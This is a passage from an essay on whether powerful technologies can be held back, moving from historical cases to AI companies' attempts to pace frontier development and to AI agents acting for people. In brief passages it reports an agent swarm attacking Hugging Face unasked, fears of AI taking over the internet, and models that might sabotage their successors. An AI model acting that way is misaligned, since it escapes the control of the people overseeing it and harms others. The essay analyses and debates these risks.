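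He argues that it would do either because of military and economic competition. A society may organise itself around any technology it likes, but if it chooses badly, it may lose wars and markets to societies that chose better. Over time, the survivors come to look alike. This is the selection mechanism from the example of the two lenders, applied to whole societies.

Dafoe also set limits on the claim, the most important being scale. Two historians can both be right when one studies a factory for a year and sees managers and engineers in an argument over which machine to buy that could go either way, while the other studies a continent over 300 years and mostly sees that countries without machines lost ground. If competition is the mechanism, determinism should also be weaker wherever competition is weaker. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly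 argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition between countries leaves their countries open to attack or coercion.

Japan is a good test because serious military competition there stopped for about two centuries. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) explains that Japanese historians reject the story that the country gave up firearms. The story comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which became a standard example of a society turning down a powerful weapon. Perrin, a professor of English, wrote that the Japanese adopted firearms on a huge scale in the 16th century and then went back to the sword. But in 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836.

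Gun-making in Japan did decline. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 and at most about 500 a year by 1700. The shogunate, the military government, restricted who could make and buy guns. Historians disagree about how much these rules mattered. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate deliberately ended the industry. Others think a country at peace had little use for new guns. On either view, the shogunate gave up very little, because it fought no serious war at home or abroad between the late 1630s and the 19th century.

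That changed after American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades Japan had rebuilt its state and army, largely on Western models. China faced many of the same foreign powers, and Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why it failed to modernise its state when Japan succeeded. China had a huge population, great wealth and centuries of experience with efficient bureaucracy, but it fell behind Europe and Japan, and its central government collapsed in the early 20th century. Foreign pressure made failing to adapt very damaging but didn't guarantee that China would adapt, which fits Dafoe's account better than the view that adaptation is inevitable.

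### Testing the rule

Drago complains that nothing could disprove the rule about quick, overwhelming advantage. If a society develops a technology early, people can conclude that it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if nobody develops it, they can conclude that it didn't. The complaint is fair when people judge the advantage after seeing whether the technology was developed. A proper test has to estimate the advantage independently of that outcome, by asking what an actor could have gained over its rivals and how soon.

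| | What restraint gives up | Who enforces it | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Copies of talented people, after a wait of 20 years or more | National governments and medical regulators | Since the late 1990s |
| Biological weapons | Little for states with nuclear weapons, more for others | Each state polices itself | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong protection against invasion | Great powers and international inspectors | Since 1970, though nine states have the bomb |
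| Mirror life | Possible new drugs | Scientists and funders | Since December 2024 |
| Guns in Japan | Little, while there was no war | The shogunate | About two centuries, and only in part |

Barnett and colleagues set human cloning aside because it would take decades to bring a competitive advantage. A government that cloned its best physicist would wait about 25 years for the clone's first results, and the clone might not become a physicist. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar received in 25 years is worth 30 cents today, and at 10% it is worth 9 cents. Cloning is also difficult. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They had needed 79 embryos to get two healthy animals. So the absence of human clones doesn't show that anyone can resist a technology that brings a quick advantage.

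The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before most of the world agreed to ban them. It already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and germs act slowly and are hard to aim. A cheap way to kill huge numbers of people would also have helped weaker states more than it helped the United States. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found it. This fits the rule quite well, since the United States saw little advantage in the weapons it gave up, while the Soviet government thought they offered a large one.

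Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the rule, although Barnett and colleagues count them as evidence for it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. By one count, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled finished bombs. These states gave up a large military advantage they could have had within years.

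However, the United States promised to defend several of these countries, which partly substituted for having their own bombs, and it could threaten to withdraw that promise. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most intense rivalry, both kept their weapons but agreed to have fewer. The world's total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The bomb's history therefore supports determinism about invention but not about universal use.

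Mirror life is a case of restraint before the technology exists. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards such a cell, warned that immune systems might fail to recognise it and said nobody should make one. Drugs made of mirror molecules might last longer in the body, but chemists can make those molecules without a mirror cell. A mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and it would have threatened its makers along with everyone else. Those conditions make restraint easy, and the two years since the warning are too short to test whether it will last.

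AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The largest case is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and the group estimates that geoengineering would cost about a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even the experiments that would show whether it is safe.

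Another case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that using them during the Covid-19 pandemic would have saved between 100,000 and a million lives. It partly blames the incentives of the ethics boards that approve medical research. A board gets blamed for approving a trial that goes badly but gets little credit for one that goes well, and nobody holds it responsible for the deaths a rejected trial would have prevented.

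AI Impacts says its biggest reason for doubt is that it isn't clear who could have collected the enormous sums these societies turned down. A country that cooled the planet would have cooled it for its rivals too, and a drug company with an earlier vaccine might not have sold many more doses. So the cases show that societies will give up wealth, and even lives, for the sake of a norm, but not that competitors will give up an advantage over each other. AI Impacts expects AI makers to profit from the value their technology creates more easily than nuclear or geoengineering companies would.

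A narrower version of the rule therefore still holds. States in a serious rivalry rarely give up a technology that would quickly strengthen them against each other, unless a more powerful state protects them or forces them to. This leaves more room for restraint than Barnett and colleagues allow, because states can arrange such protection or force.

### What delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They regard this as a small concession, but by making it they give up the claim that timing is fixed. Timing can matter a great deal, which is why few people call medicine pointless even though it only delays death.

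*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, uses the British Empire as an example. It argues that the colonies would all have become independent eventually, because Britain was too small to go on governing them. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if independence was inevitable, the way it happened mattered to the people who lived through it.

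Delay can also change the eventual outcome. Drago argues that companies have the strongest reason to build AI that helps workers while ordinary people still earn money to spend on it. Once AI has replaced enough workers, that market may shrink, and tools for human workers could fall behind permanently, much as nuclear power did. If he is right, delaying the replacement of workers by ten years could do more than postpone the same result. Drago co-founded an AI start-up, so he has a commercial interest here too.

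A country that holds back alone shrinks relative to its rivals, as the manual lender did, and if they grow much faster, they may soon be able to dictate terms to it. If all countries wait together, none falls behind, but they all miss whatever benefits the technology would have brought. For AI, these could include medical treatments, so people may die because of the delay. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts this loss and argues that anyone who wants to go faster should also defend the extra risk.

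People may also get better at acting together over time. Jan Kulveit, who has written about gradual disempowerment, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore this possibility. He admits that humanity is poorly coordinated now, but he thinks it is becoming more capable of acting deliberately, and that a civilisation with real intentions could choose its path through the available technologies. In practice, he expects a race between people who build ways to coordinate and people who build machines that make human labour worthless.

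History partly supports Kulveit. Worldwide treaties with permanent inspectors did not exist until the 20th century, so the failure of bans in the 16th century is weak evidence about what states can do now. But his argument also requires coordination to improve faster than AI does, and none of the older cases had to meet that standard.

### When belief in inevitability helps to cause it

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that forecasts of an AI-transformed society rest on philosophies of history as well as technical facts. A forecaster has to assume, for example, that past growth will continue along the same kind of curve. Theodore Modis, one forecaster they discuss, fitted a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. AI has advanced very quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote, but progress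 under heavy investment doesn't show that AI would have advanced as much without it.

They also warn that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The earlier stag hunt between two AI firms shows how this could happen. In that example, a firm did better by stopping if it was at least 47% confident that its rival would stop. If an essay convinced both firms that nobody ever stops, their confidence would fall below that level and both would race. The same essay would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms would race anyway.

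Drago also argues that if Mechanize were sure of the outcome, it wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This is less convincing, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want automation to come sooner, believing it will cure diseases and make people rich. Someone who is certain that a railway will reach her town can still reasonably work to get it there five years earlier. But if hiring more engineers speeds up automation, then persuading engineers not to join should delay it, so the engineers do have a choice about timing.

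### How each side picks its examples

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people held back from a technology, and he cautions that many of them need much more study. It is unclear, for example, whether the electric car counts as such a case. It was popular in American cities around 1900 and then lost to petrol. Some writers attribute this to fashion, because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but a simpler explanation is that the batteries were poor. If so, the electric car was not yet a powerful technology when buyers rejected it.

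Other cases may look like restraint only because a programme is still secret. In 1980, outsiders would have judged the biological weapons treaty much more favourably than historians do now.

The determinists' examples have the opposite bias. People remember the weapons that armies built and used, while abandoned plans survive in archives, if at all. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Few people have heard of it, because nobody built it. Simultaneous inventions are also easier to notice than inventions that could have appeared centuries earlier and didn't. Weavers worked for about 5,000 years without the flying shuttle, a fairly simple device introduced in 1733.

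Neither list can show how often restraint works, because nobody has counted how often people seriously tried it. The 160 successes would be an 80% success rate if people had tried to stop 200 technologies, but only 1.6% if they had tried to stop 10,000. The most relevant cases for a forecast about AI would be those where close rivals stood to gain a large, quick advantage, and the best-documented of these is nuclear weapons. A single technology is weak evidence either that restraint must fail or that it can be repeated.

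## Attempts by AI companies and governments to hold back

The AI industry's own attempts at restraint date back only to 2023. In September of that year, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release more powerful models unless its safeguards kept up with them. The promise applied whatever its rivals did, but Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

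The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of a model if that model reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described the safeguards for the nearest levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to understand them better by the time it needed them.

When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it concluded that the promise had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. It had run these safeguards since May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first one. This is modest evidence that one company's commitment can lead its rivals to make similar commitments, though the policies they copied required fairly little of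 them.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. One was that its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Another was that the US government had done little about AI safety and cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic also doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

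Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore split the policy into plans it would carry out regardless of what its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

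These reasons differ in how much they depend on competition. A company that promises to stop until it meets an impossible standard is promising to stop for good, and it would have reason to revise that promise even without rivals. The argument about pace does depend on rivals, but it differs somewhat from the manual lender's argument. Anthropic claimed that a pause might leave the world less safe, not that it would bankrupt the company. The strength of this argument depends on how much worse the rivals' AI would be, and a company that earns money by continuing is badly placed to judge that.

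Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. The episode shows that a voluntary promise may not last long enough for anyone to learn what happens to a careful lab that pauses while its rivals continue. That gives rivals a reason to trust the next one less.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In an appendix, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

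| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
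| A careless rival is level with it or close behind | No delay |

The last row, which isn't in the appendix, describes the case that neither of the two promises to delay covers. Competitive pressure is also strongest in that case. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. An earlier update made clear that it remains free to do so, but nobody had doubted that Anthropic has formal control over its own work.

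A lab could safely promise to stop if every rival stops, and the second row comes close to that promise. But Anthropic promises only to match its rivals' protections, and only if it has strong evidence about all of them. It admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, "based on what we expect from future models". A document dated the day before said that its newest released model had not met the threshold by itself, though Anthropic called this uncertain. Meeting the threshold requires two years of progress in one, so if the power of AI systems would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Whether the first row of the table applies now depends mostly on how close the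 rivals are, and OpenAI has automated much of its research too.

Careful rivals can raise the standard that Anthropic has to meet under its appendix, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI undertook to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the rival.

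A company can also refuse a particular use of its AI without slowing down. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract limited the same two uses, so the government found another supplier but may not have gained what Anthropic had denied it. Anthropic survived the refusal, and in November its shares began trading in a record-breaking debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

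### The calls to slow down together

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

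Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it helps establish common knowledge that the labs might need ways to coordinate. In a stag hunt, that knowledge could help each lab trust the others to stop. But signing a letter is easy, so it is weak evidence of what a lab would do if stopping required a large sacrifice.

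In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". But by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI was increasingly building its own successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

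Amodei also answered the objection that researchers could not do much with the extra time a pause would give them. He thinks this was correct in 2023, when people first proposed a pause, because the models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk.

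His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside inspectors the kind of access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
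- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But evaluators alone don't slow a company down. The steps that would are ones Amodei thinks no company can take by itself.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs, all American, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. The delay is somewhat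 better evidence of restraint than a statement because it can cost a company money, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

President Trump at first resisted a slowdown, but on 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines concern inspection, so a company could meet them without slowing its AI development.

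### Fourteen days and six weeks

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Amodei still rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

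Anthropic adopted a small version of the speed limit on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. It also delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

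How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how good its new model is. Suppose the new model does research *k* times as fast as the old one. If the company has to go on using the old model for *w* days, it loses

*w*(1 − 1/*k*)

days of progress. When *k* is 1.4, a 14-day wait costs 4 days and a 90-day wait costs about 26. When *k* is 10, they cost about 13 and 81 days. So the rule is cheap while new models help only a little, and it slows companies most when research is about to speed up sharply. But the cost of waiting alone also rises at exactly that point, and a company may then be most tempted to drop the rule.

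Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although they had fallen below their initial price the week before. One morning's share price can't show what investors thought of the delay, and six weeks is a short time. Still, the episode counts against the idea that any holding back would ruin a leading lab.

The November proposals met "a chilly reception" outside the company, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture". He meant that a company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. He and Amodei have disagreed all year about China and freely available models, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.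 Parekh also notes that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so a law's prospects may be different in 2027.

China's part in these attempts has so far been mainly diplomatic. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took during a state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the purpose is to keep them behind, and would then need stronger assurances before slowing their own companies.

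*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that agreement among democracies is not enough for a risk as large as the one Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, using arms control methods that can work between rivals who don't trust each other.

### What makes holding back survivable

A lab that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too. The main purpose of embedded evaluators is to check this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. An evaluator inside a company can see whether it has started a training run it promised to postpone, long before outsiders could infer this from a new product.

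METR, which works with Anthropic in this way, has already disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact this review, as it had redacted METR's study of the company's pace. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but a rival still has to trust METR about the evidence it can't see.

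An agreement also has to protect a lab that discovers a danger, because a lab that pauses alone falls behind for having tested carefully. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any model that fails. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. They all then study the danger, take precautions, and resume only when they have met agreed safety conditions. Under this scheme, a lab that reports a danger doesn't fall behind its rivals. But a rival about to release a profitable model has a strong incentive to argue that the test result doesn't apply to its model.

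Competition law is a further obstacle. In the United States, a company may slow down on its own, but rivals that agree to hold back their products may break the Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels. About a week after the September announcements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements, the same remarks that might reassure a rival. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

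Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies with an exemption could use the same meetings to discuss prices. A law that limits every company's pace would avoid much of this problem, because companies could comply without speaking to each other, just as the lenders in the earlier example could comply with a rule on human review.

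### A worked plan

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, has described such a law in some detail. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out an international effort to pace AI development, in which countries agree first and serious domestic rules follow. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) considers the reverse order, in which the United States first slows its own companies and then tries to extend the arrangement abroad. It offers four measures, from the simplest to the most difficult, and stresses that they are tentative.

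The government could begin with a temporary pause. Companies would have to stop improving their most advanced models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap and would skip it if dangerous capabilities seemed far enough away.

The next measure lets companies train models again, within limits. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. Auditors inside the company would check these shares. Because they may find it hard to tell safety research from ordinary research, they would check that the company publishes all code and results from its safety share, with few exceptions. A company has little reason to divert that share to improving its models if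 its rivals can read the results.

These figures leave 5% for everything else. A company that used to spend half its computing power on developing better models would have to cut that by 90%. But if its total computing power then doubled every year, it would be back to the old amount in a little over three years. Better methods could also get more out of each chip. This is why Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure what the models can do and adjust the shares accordingly.

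Instead of limiting shares of computing power, the government could limit which models may do AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should use for this work only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That is almost 20 times as long as Anthropic's wait. The delay would give people time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it helps build its successor, which an untrustworthy model might sabotage or shape to its own ends.

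The last measure limits risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would act on their estimates. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best arrangement if carried out well. Companies could move faster when they had good evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones that needed ten times as much computing power.

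Their example of a limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, which adds up to about 11% in a year, even though it sounds strict. If four companies each used their full allowance and their risks were independent, the total would be about 38% in a year. Assessors also can't measure such risks precisely. After reading the same company's safety argument, one competent assessor might put the monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 3%, whereas an auditor can count a share of computing power.

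One objection to slowing American companies first is that Chinese companies would overtake them. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, and could also steal the models or the methods behind them, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. This reply weakens as Chinese companies make more of their progress on their own, because that progress would continue at full speed. Slowing American companies can therefore provide some time to reach an international agreement, but it would provide much time only if the American lead were already large.

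### Who would control the pace

The main objection to ending the race by agreement or by law is that an authority able to stop every competitor from building powerful AI would itself have a great deal of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. With no rivals left to undercut its decisions, a singleton could solve the coordination problem. But there would also be nobody to resist a bad decision or show that something else worked better.

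Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, thinks top-down control of this kind is itself dangerous. The people at the top might abuse it, or they might sincerely impose a mistaken idea of what is good. Any resulting tyranny could last much longer than earlier ones, especially if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused orders.

The objection gets stronger if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build. Suppose better methods cut the computing power that a given model needs by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Inspectors who now need to watch a few enormous data centres would have to watch thousands of ordinary ones, and monitoring that began with a few companies could spread to much of the economy. Slowing AI research would help by slowing these improvements, but it wouldn't stop them everywhere.

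One reply is that a singleton need not be a government or a ruler. Bostrom's definition also covers a strong set of shared rules with effective means of enforcing them. States could act as one on AI training alone, by agreeing on a limit and checking one another's compliance, while still disagreeing about taxes, religion and other matters. Nuclear inspections work in roughly this way, and they do not amount to a world government.

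Another reply is that a race can concentrate power too. If AI that builds better AI gives its owner a decisive lead, the winner may gain the same power as a singleton, but without a treaty or court to restrain it. A few executives already make decisions that affect everybody. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow.

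Karpf's point applies even if Amodei is sincere. A limit on the share of computing power that each company may use for research preserves the companies' ranking, because a company with ten times its rival's computing power would still have ten times as much for research. Newcomers would find it harder to catch up, and the leaders would collect profits in the meantime. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture is therefore worth taking seriously as an objection to how a law is written, but it doesn't show that the companies could safely carry on without one.

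The form of the rule also affects how easily a government could misuse it. Lifland and colleagues admit that their limit on risk would be less robust against malicious or incompetent officials, because risk assessment is subjective. A president could pressure the assessors to approve a friendly company and halt a hostile one. A fixed share of computing power is a cruder measure of danger, but it is harder to manipulate in this way because outsiders can check whether the government applies it equally. Legislators could further reduce the risk of misuse by giving the powers to inspect and to punish to different bodies, and by making the limits expire unless they vote to renew them.

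The objection still stands after these replies, but how serious it is depends on how much power a given agreement needs and who could take that power back. An agreement that any member state can leave is much less like a tyranny than a world government is, but it is also easier to break.

### What would count as success

The simplest measure of success is whether AI capabilities grow more slowly than they would have otherwise. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe how fast the companies would have gone without an agreement. A real slowdown could also go unnoticed. If the pace of progress had doubled and an agreement then cut it by a quarter, AI would still be advancing one and a half times as fast as before it doubled. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast".

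A slower pace also helps only if people use the extra time. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are an example, although the number doesn't show how serious the faults were. A better test would be whether outside evaluators find a company's safety arguments more convincing after a delay than before.

By early December 2026, companies had let inspectors in and had briefly delayed work by their own choice, but they had not put a shared limit on the pace of development into effect. Joint restraint therefore remains mostly a proposal. That would change if an agreement required a lab to hold back a model that it was ready to build and would otherwise have built, and its rivals could confirm that it had complied.

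Anthropic faces a smaller test in January, when its six-week delay ends. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it does so while rivals keep training, Anthropic will be in the situation that led it to withdraw its promise to pause.

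## Keeping control through AI that acts for people

An agreement to slow AI down works only if rivals join. The owner of the manual lender might prefer a plan she can carry out alone. She could dismiss her loan officers, buy AI as good as her competitor's, and tell it to run the business for the purposes she cares about. The AI would compete on her behalf, so she would no longer have to compete as a decision-maker.

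In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what they value. Most people today supply both labour and values, since they work to support themselves and their families. Carlsmith expects AI to outcompete people at almost all labour in the long run, unless societies restrict competition very severely. Human values could still compete if AI supplied the labour to serve them. He finds this picture rather alien and isn't sure that values and labour can be separated so neatly.

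### The strategy-stealing assumption

The main argument for the plan comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). Christiano considers an AI that has aims people don't share and is trying to gain influence over the long-run future. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of people of similar size could use a matching one and gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources, such as money or computing power, that they can later use for whatever they want.

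The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a sure way to win. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Nobody has a similar proof for economies or wars. Christiano offered the assumption for use in arguments, and the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that it was a goal, since people would have to work to make it true.

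The reasoning is that very different aims require the same things at first. For example, an AI that aims to fill the world with paper clips and an AI that works for people who want hospitals both need money, energy and protection from attack. The second AI can therefore do everything the first does until it is time to build.

Suppose people and the AI loyal to them hold 99% of the world's wealth, and an AI with other aims holds 1%. If both grow their wealth at the same rate, people still have 99% after a century. If people's wealth grows by 20% a year and the rival's by 25%, the rival catches up after about 113 years. If the rival's grows by 50% a year instead, it catches up after about 21 years. Equal growth also preserves the shares within humanity, so a person who starts with no wealth has none for a loyal AI to grow.

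For the assumption to hold, people need AI that is as capable as any rival's and pursues their aims just as effectively. Resources must remain useful for many purposes, so that people lose little by deciding late how to use them. An actor with a small share of resources must not be able to destroy everyone else's. People also have to use the strategy, and Christiano worried that some would instead give their resources to a disloyal AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

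### AI delegates so far

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes a shift from contests between people to contests between their agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small contest of this kind, AI agents bought and sold things for employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week. Two of the four runs mixed a stronger model with a weaker one, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. People with the stronger agent completed about two more deals on average, and the stronger agent sold the same item for $2.68 more.

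*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found the same kind of gap, with buyers who had weaker agents paying roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. A household that spent $50,000 a year through a weaker agent would lose about $1,000. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It argues that neither is likely to solve the problem easily, but also notes that agents could protect people against online platforms, which now have great power over their users.

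Giving everyone the same model may not produce equal results either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially depending on whom the agent represented. This suggests that people can influence what their agents achieve, though some may make the results worse.

Many people may not want an AI to act for them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that users preferred an AI adviser they could override to a delegate that might have done better for them. One user explained, "I still have full control". The preference is reasonable, but an owner who insists on approving every move can't copy the strategy of a rival who lets an AI act without approval.

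### Strategies that people can't copy

Even when both sides have equally capable AI, some aims may be harder to give an AI than others. For example, a program can count clicks more easily than it can measure whether an article did its reader any good. AI researchers call the extra burden of making AI pursue the right aims an alignment tax. Better research could lower it, but Carlsmith argues that good values could still be at a disadvantage even if it fell to zero.

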